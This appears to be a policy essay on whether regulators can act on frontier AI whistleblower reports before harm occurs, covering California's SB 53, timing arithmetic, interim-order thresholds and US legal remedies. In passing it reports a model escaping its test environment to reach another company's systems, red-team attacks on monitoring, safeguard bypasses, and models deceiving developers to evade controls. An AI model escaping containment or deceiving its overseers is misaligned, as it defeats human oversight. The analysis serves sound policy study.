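# Whether regulators can act on AI safety disclosures before harm occurs

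## From a protected report to a reduced risk

An AI safety disclosure is a warning, usually from somebody who works at an AI company, that the company's technology could cause serious harm. Since 2025, new laws have forbidden some AI companies from punishing employees who take such warnings to the government. These laws protect the employee, but reducing the danger depends on whether staff at the agency that receives the warning can understand the problem, investigate it and stop the activity before harm occurs.

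These companies are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators usually identify them by how much computation they use to train a model. For example, California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

Before the public can use a new model, developers use it inside the company to write code, generate training data and run research, which researchers call internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what outsiders would need to know to judge the danger, including how capable the internal models are, how long they run without human direction, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone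 has tested if a model can fool its own monitors. Some employees know these things, but policymakers mostly do not, and outsiders who get access tend to be there by invitation. In one case that Charnock and colleagues cite, a staff member of the testing organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

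A protected disclosure is a report of danger or lawbreaking for which the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. Such laws tend to require that the report concern an eligible subject and that the employee follow an accepted procedure, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for the state's governor. In AI, most of the difficulty comes from the first requirement, because many older laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, and a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may break no law. Newer statutes and bills therefore protect some reports of serious danger as well.

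### The links of the chain

A report reduces a risk only if several steps succeed in order. Someone must notice a danger and report it, and the report must reach a body with jurisdiction. Officials there must understand it, obtain evidence, have a suitable legal power, and use that power in time. The company must then comply. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) divides the government's part into detection, escalation and response, and identifies gaps in all three in the US federal government.

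A hypothetical case illustrates these links. A safety engineer at a frontier developer tests a new model and finds that it can give a persistent user expert help in making a biological weapon. The company's safety policy prohibits releasing a model that gives such help. Executives add a filter, judge it good enough and keep the release date, which is six weeks away.

Even noticing the risk can be difficult. The failed test is evidence about what strangers might later do with the model, and a competent colleague can look at the same numbers and conclude that the filter will hold. Wasil and colleagues describe a similar disagreement in one of their scenarios. Some scientists worry because they cannot rule out that someone will get around the safeguards, but the executives side with the less worried scientists, and someone gets around the safeguards within a few months of release.

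The engineer could lose her job and a lot of money by reporting. Employees at leading AI companies receive much of their pay in shares that they cannot freely sell. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Even confidentiality agreements that no court would enforce deter employees, because those who signed them do not know they are unenforceable. Whistleblower law mainly addresses these deterrents to reporting.

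Say the engineer goes ahead anyway, and in the second week she calls a government hotline. The people who answer may have no authority over AI models and would then have to find someone who does. In 2024 the US government had no clear hub to receive voluntary reports about AI capabilities, according to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). Wasil and colleagues describe a staffer who receives an alarming report and does not know whom to tell.

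Once a report reaches the right office, someone there has to understand what a failed capability test means, including how much the model adds to what a determined person could find in a library and whether the filter was on during the test. A senior official without the relevant background may not see why the result is alarming and may drop the matter, which is why Wasil and colleagues want hotlines staffed by people trained in AI emergencies.

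The engineer's account gives officials a lead, but to act against a company they will usually also want the test records, and perhaps an independent expert to repeat the test on the model. Both require the company's cooperation or a legal right to demand access. Officials who request one particular test file can inadvertently reveal to the company who made the report.

Suppose the file arrives in week four and shows she was right. Officials would then need a stop power, meaning legal authority to order a company to halt, restrict or reverse the training, internal use or release of a model. A power to fine companies for misleading the public would not prevent the release. Ideally, officials could also issue an interim order, which temporarily stops the company while they investigate. But if the planned release breaks no law, they may have nothing to enforce. LawAI, a legal research organisation,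 gives the file-sharing service Napster as an example of how law can lag behind technology. When Napster started in 1999, it was unclear whether its practices were illegal, and by the time courts had resolved the question, many new sites with slightly different technology had appeared.

The regulator also has to act in time. The response time runs from the arrival of the report to when a measure takes effect at the company, and the time to harm runs from the same arrival to the harm that the report warns of. A model's release is not yet a harm, but it can rule out some remedies. An order in week seven can still take down a model that the company offers as an online service, but no order can recall the copies once the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt development and secure the weights within 48 hours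 of detecting the warning signs of their gravest scenario, in which an AI system speeds up AI research until its developers lose control of it.

Even a timely order reduces risk only if it changes what the company does. The company can ask a court to suspend the order. It can also postpone the public release but keep using the model internally, which may carry its own risks, and officials will not know about this use unless they check.

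If each of the eight links holds four times in five, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain holds about one time in six (0.8^8 ≈ 0.17). The numbers are made up, but they show how a system can look reliable at every stage and still fail most of the time. The last links also affect the second one. *Whistleblowing in financial practice* (Al-Thani and Wright, 2026) reviews theories of why people report, including expectancy theory, which holds that people do so partly because they believe a report will end the wrongdoing. Engineers who see nothing come of a colleague's warning to an agency have less reason to send their own.

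However, a disclosure can sometimes reduce risk without formal regulatory action. Al-Thani and Wright note that whistleblowers usually report inside the organisation first, and a manager or board that listens can fix the problem without involving a regulator. A phone call from an official might also persuade a company to postpone a launch that no law forbids.

### Four possible results

If an order, or that telephone call, holds the model back in week five and the company uses the delay to repair the safeguards, the action counts as prevention because it takes effect before any of the harm occurs. The repair matters as much as the delay, since a company that waits two months and then releases the same model has only postponed the danger.

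Interruption stops further harm after some has already occurred. The company releases the model on schedule, somebody misuses it, and the agency gets the company to withdraw it before others do the same. How much this helps depends on the type of harm. Withdrawing a model that helps people commit fraud protects later victims, but if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the first misuse could cause most of the harm.

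After-the-fact accountability covers penalties, compensation and findings of fault. The engineer's report may be very valuable at this stage because it proves that the company knew about the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the tobacco industry as an example. Cigarette companies had confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, but kept casting doubt on this in public. Litigation eventually exposed the evidence, and a 1998 settlement required the companies to pay an estimated $200 to $240 billion over 25 years. By then the public health crisis had lasted for decades.

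The fourth result is deterrence, where companies behave better because somebody might report them, even if nobody does. For example, executives at a second developer delay a model they have doubts about because they know that any of their engineers could call the same hotline. Charnock and colleagues cite research from 2005 which found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. This makes the mechanism plausible, although an audit that is sure to happen is a stronger incentive than a colleague who might talk. Deterrence is also the hardest of the four results to observe, because it succeeds when harmful behavior doesn't happen.

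### Protecting the engineer and reducing the risk

Suppose the company fires the engineer in week three, and she sues and wins. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the usual remedy is compensation for the harm she suffered, often through money or reinstatement. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress, would go somewhat further by providing reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and litigation costs, among other remedies (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). If a court orders all of that a year later, the law has worked as written, but the model has been on the market for eleven months with the same filter.

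A ban on retaliation regulates how an employer treats an employee, so a judge hearing a retaliation case has to decide why the company fired her. Somebody else, with separate powers, has to decide whether the model is safe to release. This division is not a drafting error. Officials can also use an engineer's information to stop a release even if she has no legal protection and the company fires her.

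Suppose there are ten dangers of this kind, each known to one employee, and each reported danger has a one in five chance of being averted. If two of the ten employees speak up, the expected number of dangers averted is 0.4. If a good protection law raises the number who report to six, the expected number rises to 1.2. But if no agency can stop anything and no company yields to pressure, the chance of averting a reported danger is zero, and the additional reports would not avert any more dangers. The prospect of being reported could still deter some companies if they feared embarrassment or later penalties.

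The confusion between the two aims also appears in research, where "effective" has more than one definition. Under one that Al-Thani and Wright report, whistleblowing is effective if the disclosure at least partly causes the wrongdoing to stop within a reasonable time. Another requires only that the organisation open an investigation or take corrective steps, such as changing a policy. Under the second definition, the engineer succeeds on the day the company begins an internal review, even if it releases the model the next morning.

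### The disagreement

Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025) argue in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* that whistleblower protections can work as an early warning system and reduce risk before a public safety crisis. Several specialists surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) took a similar view. The core of the argument is hard to dispute, because insiders see the early signs first and an agency cannot use its powers against a danger it has never heard of. Cortese and colleagues also cite figures from 2007 showing that whistleblowers detected 43% of fraud cases in private corporations, compared with 19% for professional auditors. This is good evidence that insiders notice problems, but weaker evidence that their reports prevent harm, since a detected fraud has usually already begun.

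The supporters' own examples also tend to leave out what happens after a report is made. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an employee had foreseen the recent escape of an OpenAI model from its test environment and told a government body. They discuss whether the law would have protected that employee, but not what the government body would have done.

Sceptics argue that an agency that cannot act quickly or stop the company can only file the engineer's report, wait, and punish the company afterwards. LawAI favours whistleblower laws but describes them as "essentially an information-gathering authority", and its *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences reports under the Californian law will have. The objection is also moral, because a law that encourages engineers to risk their careers is hard to justify if their reports change nothing.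 *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (Near and Miceli, 1995) argued that it is inappropriate to encourage people to blow the whistle without knowing something about what makes it work, and found research on that question "woefully absent" at the time.

Supporters can reply that even when officials can't issue a stop order, they can use the information to pressure a company informally, warn other agencies, or persuade legislators to create the missing power. The dispute is therefore largely about the facts of the later steps between a report and a reduced risk, and about how often pressure works without legal force.

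Dates would do more than counts of reports to settle whether regulators can act before harm occurs. Each case would need the dates when the warning reached the agency, when a measure took effect and when any harm occurred. A run of cases in which officials acted on a report before harm occurred would support the view that regulators can act in time, especially if those officials had no formal power to stop anything. That view would be weaker if officials often held a clear warning for months and acted only after people were hurt. It would also matter which step failed, because a slow investigation and a missing power need different remedies.

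Famous cases are a poor sample for judging whether protected reports reduce risk, because when an inspector removes a danger in time, there is no disaster to write about. Comparisons are better evidence. For example, researchers could compare accident rates at workplaces that inspectors visited after a tip with rates at similar workplaces they did not visit. To detect deterrence, researchers would have to compare how companies behaved before and after a protection law took effect, using companies the law did not cover as a control.

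## What reasoning about timing shows

Once a report reaches an agency, officials can act before harm occurs only if their response time, R, is shorter than the time to harm, T. Their chance of doing so depends on how fast they respond and how the harm arrives. The arithmetic below uses illustrative numbers because AI regulators have too short a record for anyone to measure the real ones.

Suppose officials have a 0.5 chance of understanding the report, a 0.6 chance of then getting the evidence, and a 0.5 chance of having a suitable power and using it. The chance of prevention is then 0.15 times the chance that R is shorter than T.

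Suppose a disclosure warns of a single event, such as the theft of a model's weights, that takes 180 days to happen on average and is equally likely on any day if it hasn't already happened. The chance that it has not happened by day R is e^(−R/180). An agency that responds in 30 days acts first about 85% of the time. At 90 days this falls to 61%, and at 365 days to 13%. An agency that takes 180 days acts first only 37% of the time, because a few very long waits raise the average.

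With a 90-day response, the chain succeeds about 9% of the time (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.61). Cutting the response to 30 days raises this to 13%. Even an instant response would raise it only to 15%, because the other three links, including a usable power, all hold only 15% of the time. Legislators could do slightly better, reaching 16%, by leaving the response at 90 days and raising the chance of a usable power from 0.5 to 0.9. But the same new power helps a slow agency less, raising the total only from 2% to 4% if the response takes a year.

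### How the harm arrives

Many dangers in AI are tied to a specific date. Suppose a company discloses that it will publish a dangerous model's weights in 60 days. A regulator's order can prevent the release only if it comes before then. An agency that cut its response time from a year to 90 days would have improved a lot, but it would still act too late in every case like this one.

Other harms build up gradually. If fraudsters use a model to steal at a steady rate over 24 months, an agency that stops them at month 6 is too late to prevent the first losses but still averts three quarters of the total.

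| Response time | Chance of acting before a random one-off harm (mean 180 days) | Chance of acting before a release on day 60 | Share of a steady 24-month harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 85% | 100% | 96% |
| 90 days | 61% | 0% | 88% |
| 180 days | 37% | 0% | 75% |
| 365 days | 13% | 0% | 50% |

Agencies with the same average response time can also differ in how often they act in time. Suppose one agency takes 90 days over every report, while another handles half of its reports in 10 days and the other half in 170. Both average 90 days, but only the second ever acts before the release on day 60, and it does so for half of its reports. It would do better still if its staff could identify the urgent reports and put them in the fast half, but that requires someone to understand the reports on the day they arrive.

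### When a temporary stop is worth its cost

Regulators spend much of their response time finding out whether the danger is real. An interim order lets them act before they have finished, at the risk of stopping something harmless.

Let p be the probability that the harm happens if the company carries on during the period the order would cover. Let L be the size of the loss, e the fraction of the expected loss that the order removes, and C the cost of the delay. On average the order saves p × e × L, so it is worth issuing when

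p × e × L > C, or equivalently when p > p\* = C/(eL).

If the delay costs $50 million, the order works half the time, and the loss would be $10 billion, then p\* is 1%. For a loss of $1 billion, it would be 10%.

The timing model helps to estimate p. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a report is right, and that if it is right, the harm arrives at random with a mean of 180 days. If the report is right, the chance of harm within 90 days is 39%, so p for a 90-day order is 10% of that, or 3.9%, well above the 1% threshold. The order would save about $197 million on average and cost $50 million. Officials could justify it even if they thought the report had only a 1-in-35 chance of being right.

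A threshold this low would be hard to defend in public because nearly all the orders would look like false alarms. If officials issue a hundred orders, each when the probability of harm is exactly 1%, about 99 of them will delay a model that would have hurt nobody. The hundred delays cost $5 billion, and the one order that prevents real harm saves $5 billion on average, so the policy breaks even.

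A wrong stop may also do damage beyond the delay. A court may award the company compensation, and judges may trust the agency less next time. If this extra damage is W, and it arises only when there was no real danger, the threshold rises to (C + W)/(eL + W), which is 4.8% when W is $200 million.

Legal standards of proof can raise the threshold much higher. Suppose a law lets officials act only if harm is more likely than not. If the chance of the $10 billion loss were 10%, a delay costing $50 million would prevent $500 million in losses on average, but officials could not order it. With these values of e and L, a 50% standard makes sense only if the delay costs $2.5 billion.

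Legislators can avoid much of this problem by choosing carefully what officials have to prove. In the earlier example of the safety engineer, the chance that somebody builds a weapon in the next three months may be tiny, but officials could perhaps show beyond serious dispute that the model failed its test and that the filter is easy to get around. A law could require strong proof of those facts, then let officials order a stop even if the probability of an enormous loss is small.

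### Why not wait and make the company pay?

Governments could also make companies pay for any harm they cause instead of setting safety rules, in the hope that this makes them careful. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four considerations for choosing between the two approaches: who knows more about the risk, whether whoever causes the harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

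*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) models the first three mathematically. A company spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, a(x). If an accident would cause harm h, the socially optimal level of care minimises x + a(x)h. But the company faces a lawsuit only with probability q, and it cannot pay more than its assets, y. It therefore minimises x + a(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If q is below 1, or the harm exceeds the assets, the company takes too little care. For example, a developer with $1 billion in assets and a 50% chance of being sued over a $10 billion disaster expects to pay $500 million, a twentieth of the damage.

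Regulators in this model can't see how dangerous each company is, so they set a single standard, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones. In Shavell's numerical example, the harm each company would cause is spread evenly between $10,000 and $100,000, and the best single standard requires each to spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than this standard if companies have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, or $70,000 and a 65% chance. The standard does better if they have $60,000 and a 50% chance.

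Combining regulation and liability is best in the two milder cases. Regulators can then lower the standard to $70 or $76, because the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. In the case with $60,000 and 50%, adding liability to the rule has no benefit.

The argument from inability to pay is strong for small AI developers and for the worst AI disasters. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay for a $10 billion loss, but no company could pay for a pandemic. Lawsuits may also be unlikely. Shavell observes that companies can escape lawsuits when a harm is hard to trace, as with a lung cancer that might come from a workplace or from X-rays. Someone who used an AI model to plan an attack might likewise leave little evidence of which model they used.

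The main argument for liability is that frontier developers know far more about their models than officials do. But a protected disclosure removes part of that advantage. An official who reads the engineer's test results learns how dangerous one company's product is, which the regulator in Shavell's model can't observe. Disclosures therefore strengthen the case for acting before harm, provided that officials understand them and have the power to act on them. They also weaken the objection that regulation costs more to run than liability. Courts act only after harm has occurred, whereas inspectors cost money every year, and the cost of an agency that investigates only when it receives a warning falls somewhere in between.

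Governments can also punish a dangerous act whether or not it leads to harm. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of an act that brings somebody a benefit of 50 but has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty that applies only after harm will deter people only if they have at least 500 to lose, because a 10% chance of losing 500 costs them 50 on average. A penalty that is sure to follow the act itself deters anyone who has at least 50. By the same reasoning, a fine for releasing a model that failed its safety test could deter a company that the threat of damages would not. Shavell suggests that an injunction, a court order forbidding the activity, may be the best method when a firm could cause great harm and has few assets.

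### What irreversibility adds

Two papers from 1974 give a further reason to stop early, even if officials care only about average results. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* concluded that an efficient policy will generally place some limits on activities that might permanently damage the environment. Claude Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* considered a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

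Waiting lets an official use information that arrives later. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring $250 million in benefits, $50 million of it in the first three months. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publication would also cause a loss of $4 billion. Publishing now is worth $50 million on average (250 − 0.05 × 4,000), so an official who looks only at the average would allow it.

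But suppose three months of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. The company could then publish only if the model is safe. Waiting is worth $190 million on average (0.95 × 200), even after losing the first three months of benefits. That is $140 million more than publishing now, although publishing now also looked worthwhile.

The result changes if the company can withdraw the model. Suppose it offers the model as an online service, and a dangerous model would do $400 million of damage before the tests finished and the company withdrew it. Launching at once is now worth $220 million, more than waiting. So the argument supports an early stop much more strongly for publishing weights than for an ordinary product launch.

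The value of delay also depends on learning something during it. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* points out that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved. In the example, if the tests were uninformative, the company would lose $50 million by waiting and still face the same gamble. An interim order is therefore much more useful to an agency that can get the model tested within three months than to one that will spend that time looking for a tester.

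*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the general result holds more widely than many had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to accept less now in exchange for more later. In a laboratory experiment, Rauchs and Willinger found strong support for the prediction that people keep their options open when they expect more information (*Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, 1996). Their experiment is evidence about how people choose, and doesn't settle what a regulator should do.

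The word "irreversible" is also ambiguous. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, objects that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. If officials could stop anything irreversible in that sense, they could stop everything. It seems better to ask how much of the harm a later order could still undo. An order could undo almost none of the harm from published model weights. It could undo much more of the harm from an online service by withdrawing it, although people would keep whatever the model had already told them.

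### What delay costs

A stop order can do harm. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, notes that delay often reduces the total benefits gradually and sometimes means missing a window of opportunity altogether. A temporary stop can therefore have permanent effects, for instance if a model would have helped doctors during an epidemic that is over by the time the order ends.

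These costs belong in C, and they can be large. If the delay also held back a medical tool that would have saved 100 lives, and officials valued each life at $10 million, C would rise from $50 million to $1.05 billion, and the threshold for an interim order would rise from 1% to 21%. The case for stopping the model would be much weaker, though a narrower order that left doctors with access might avoid most of the cost.

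Critics of pauses also worry that careful developers will fall behind careless ones. That would mostly affect e, the effectiveness of the order. If a competitor offers a similar model with weaker safeguards, many of the people who would have misused the first model will switch to the second. If e falls from 0.5 to 0.05 as a result, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. If the switch makes the world more dangerous overall, e is negative and no probability of harm justifies the order. This objection is stronger against a long pause than against a stop of a few weeks, because a competitor is unlikely to build a frontier model in a few weeks, though it may already have one.

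### Where the model breaks down

Multiplying the probabilities of each link gives the right overall chance of success only if each probability assumes that the earlier links succeeded. Using averages across agencies can give a very wrong answer. If three links each succeed half the time on average, multiplying them gives 12.5%. But if half of all agencies have a 0.9 chance at every link and the other half have a 0.1 chance, all three links succeed about 37% of the time on average. Reports then mostly succeed at the good agencies and mostly fail at the bad ones, so it matters a great deal where an employee sends one.

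Links can also work against each other. Investigators who take longer usually find better evidence, but they give the harm more time to happen. If 90 days of work gives a 0.6 chance of sufficient evidence and 180 days gives 0.9, the chance of getting that evidence before the random one-off harm occurs is 36% for the shorter investigation and 33% for the longer one.

The assumption that harm is equally likely every day is also doubtful. Insiders may report only when a danger is already close, which would make T shorter than the model assumes. Or the danger could start low and grow as more people get access to a model. If the daily risk rises in proportion to the time elapsed and the mean is still 180 days, an agency that responds in 90 days acts before the harm 82% of the time rather than 61%, but one that takes a year does so only 4% of the time. The model also omits deterrence, which can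 work without any report.

Perhaps the most serious problem is that T can change once the company learns of the investigation. Suppose the release is due on day 60 and officials could have an order ready on day 50. On day 20 they ask for the test records. Executives guess what is coming and move the launch to day 40, so the order would be ten days too late. Other companies might postpone the launch instead. Officials who fear an early launch could issue the interim order with the first request for records, but they would then have little evidence beyond the engineer's word.

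## What US law lets regulators do with a report

The timing model used a 50% chance that officials would have a suitable power and use it, which may be too high for the US. In early December 2026, no US law written for frontier AI expressly let an agency stop an AI model because an insider had reported a danger. Officials would have to rely on older, more general laws, most of which require them to convince a judge that the company is breaking the law or is about to.

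### Who can report what in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It matters more than other state laws because most employees of the leading American developers live in California. It protects employees who report that a developer has broken the act, for example by lying about its safety work. It also protects some employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company is acting legally.

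A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A huge cyberattack by a person who uses the model as a tool therefore falls outside the definition.

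The protection for reporting dangers that break no law applies only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The safety engineer in the earlier example almost certainly qualifies, but a colleague who trains the model and happens to see her results may not. LawAI expects that courts may have to decide how far the term extends. The act does not protect contractors, although developers often hire them to test models.

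The engineer can take her warning to the state's Attorney General, to a federal authority, or to a manager or colleague with authority over the problem. The list omits the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state agency that receives incident reports from AI companies. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a legal violation to any government agency, but an engineer who warned OES about a danger that broke no law might have no protection.

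She can also call the Attorney General's hotline. Staff must refer calls to the appropriate government authority, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It isn't obvious which authority that would be for a model that is dangerous but legal.

Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly, except with anyone accused in them. If the engineer used this channel six weeks before the launch, the company would owe her one update before the model came out, and the directors might not hear of her warning until weeks afterward.

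### What the two offices can do

The Attorney General and OES may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. OES must review the incident reports developers send and may review those from the public, but the act sets no deadline for either. Large developers also send OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries could alert officials to dangers that outsiders can't see, though the act gives OES no right to demand the tests behind them.

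From January 2027, OES must produce an annual anonymised summary of critical safety incidents for the legislature and the governor, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. Legislators may learn from these summaries that regulators lack a power, but a summary can appear up to a year after a warning, too late to help anyone act on it. The public can't obtain the individual reports, because the act exempts them from the state's public records law.

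The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties but face none of these penalties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that legislators had earlier cut the cap from $10 million. A $1 million fine would do little to deter a company that would lose $50 million by delaying a launch, unless the Attorney General can count many violations.

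SB 53 provides one fast court remedy, which protects the employee. A judge can issue a temporary injunction on "reasonable cause" to believe that the company has retaliated, and the order stays in force while the company appeals. The engineer could therefore be back at work within weeks, but the law provides no equivalent order to stop the company from releasing the model she warned about.

### When the company itself must report

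A frontier developer must tell OES about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but that authority can be a police force or a public safety agency. LawAI describes these urgent reports as going to OES, but the statute doesn't require that. OES could therefore learn of an emergency as late as 15 days after the developer discovers it.

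The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require harm to have occurred.

SB 53 requires a company to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that discovers thieves have copied its best model therefore has no duty under the act to tell the state if nobody has yet been hurt. Yet the theft can't be undone, and whatever the thieves do with the model comes later. The act's employee protections use a slightly wider definition, which also counts damage to property, but that definition only helps determine who is a covered employee and doesn't add to what the company must report.

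Harm caused when a catastrophic risk materialises also counts as an incident. A report of it can help officials limit further damage or prevent a repetition, but it comes too late to prevent the first injuries.

Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so it would not count if a model copied itself to someone else's servers and did nothing else.

Deception is an exception because a developer must report it even if nobody has been hurt. The duty applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This gives the state its best chance of an early warning from a company, although the company first judges whether its model was deceptive and whether the risk increased materially. The company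 also can't report deception it doesn't detect.

The recent escape of an OpenAI model shows how uncertain these definitions can be. Sayidali and colleagues recount that, during a cybersecurity evaluation, the model broke out of its test environment through an unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If no one was injured, the escape doesn't count as a loss of control under SB 53. It might count as deception, but lawyers could argue over whether the model deceived anybody and whether the evaluation was "designed to elicit" the model's behavior.

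An earlier version of the bill covered a wider set of incidents, but legislators responded to opponents' concerns by narrowing some of the categories to events that result in harm. The 24-hour duty therefore mostly applies when people have already been hurt and more are in danger, which makes it a tool for interrupting harm that is already under way.

The engineer's failed test is not one of these kinds of incident. Her employer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, but may wait until the day it releases the model. Unless she reports the result herself, California may learn of it only when the public does. This is a strong argument for protecting her, regardless of what officials can do with her report.

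### Is there really no power to intervene?

LawAI found that OES "lacks clear powers to compel companies to change their behavior" and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law. The act's text supports the conclusion about OES. The office can receive, review, forward and summarise reports, and it can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of the state's, but it can't order a developer to do anything to a model.

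The conclusion about the Attorney General is also correct, but it limits regulators less than it seems to, because a large developer that breaks its own safety framework breaks the law. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. If the engineer's employer has published its rule against releasing any model that gives expert help with biological weapons, releasing this one would probably violate SB 53, and her test results would be the main evidence.

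Executives could reply that the filter brings the model within the rule, or they could change the rule. A large developer must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, which seems to allow it to drop an inconvenient promise before a launch and explain the change afterwards. A developer could also promise very little from the start. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that xAI complies with a framework of cursory and general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. Perversely, the companies that make the most specific commitments give the Attorney General the most to enforce.

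Under SB 53, even a clear violation leads only to a fine. But the act doesn't limit remedies under other laws, so an Attorney General who wanted to stop the release could seek an injunction under those laws.

### Older laws that could stop a model

California's unfair competition law is probably the best candidate for blocking a release in advance. It lets a court issue an injunction against a company that engages or "proposes to engage" in any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. The Attorney General could argue that a release in breach of SB 53 is an unlawful practice and ask a judge to forbid it. The company would probably answer that legislators had chosen a fine as the penalty for breaking SB 53. But remedies under the unfair competition law normally add to those in other laws, and SB 53 preserves existing remedies, so the Attorney General would have a reasonable argument.

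The judge's order will usually depend on what the company did wrong. If the company made a false statement about its safety tests, the obvious remedy is to make it correct the statement. It could then still release the model.

Public nuisance law doesn't require officials to find a breach of another statute. In California, a nuisance includes anything harmful to health, and it is public when it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Judges can forbid a public nuisance if the interference is serious and unreasonable. But officials would have to show that a model nobody has used yet threatens such an interference, and judges tend to want strong evidence before they forbid a harm that hasn't started.

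Nuisance cases can also take many years. Santa Clara County sued lead paint manufacturers in 2000, and other local governments in California joined. The remaining companies settled for $305 million in 2019. The case shows that nuisance law can reach a product that companies sold legally, but the paint had already been on the walls for decades.

The Attorney General has also negotiated a kind of power to stop a model's release. California supervises charities, and a nonprofit controls OpenAI, so the company needed to satisfy the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, before it restructured in October 2025. Under their agreement, a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require OpenAI to halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Bonta can't make that decision for the committee. Still, an OpenAI employee with an urgent warning might do better to go to this committee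 than to any regulator in the country, because it can act without proving anything to a judge. The agreement binds only OpenAI, and other states could not easily copy it for a developer with no charitable assets.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can ask a court for an injunction when it has reason to believe that a company is breaking, or is about to break, a law the FTC enforces. The main one forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. This definition fits a chatbot that endangers its users better than a model that helps a customer attack strangers.

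The FTC could more easily argue that a company deceived the public by promising safeguards it didn't use. It has also obtained orders that cover a company's technology. A 2021 settlement required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The company had already used the photos, so the case is better evidence that an order can cover a model than that the FTC can act before harm.

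In June 2026, the federal government used a much faster power: export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Without first going to court, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for all customers. Officials acted after learning of a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, according to Fortune (2026).

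This is a serious counterexample to the view that American officials can only wait for harm to occur. But Bullock calls the legal authority potentially questionable, because it wasn't designed for frontier AI, and notes that Anthropic had no due process. Export controls are also poorly suited to some dangers. For example, they don't obviously let officials stop a company's American employees from using a dangerous model internally.

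### What officials must prove to a judge

Federal mine inspectors can order people out of a dangerous mine without first asking a court. Officials who want to stop a model under unfair competition, nuisance or consumer protection law would usually have to sue. A trial can take years, so they would ask for a preliminary injunction, which restrains the company until the trial is over.

In federal court the usual test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 2008 case about whether the US Navy's sonar exercises harmed whales. Whoever asks for the order must show that they are likely to win the case, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that the order is in the public interest. The Supreme Court rejected a lower court's view that a mere possibility of irreparable harm could be enough.

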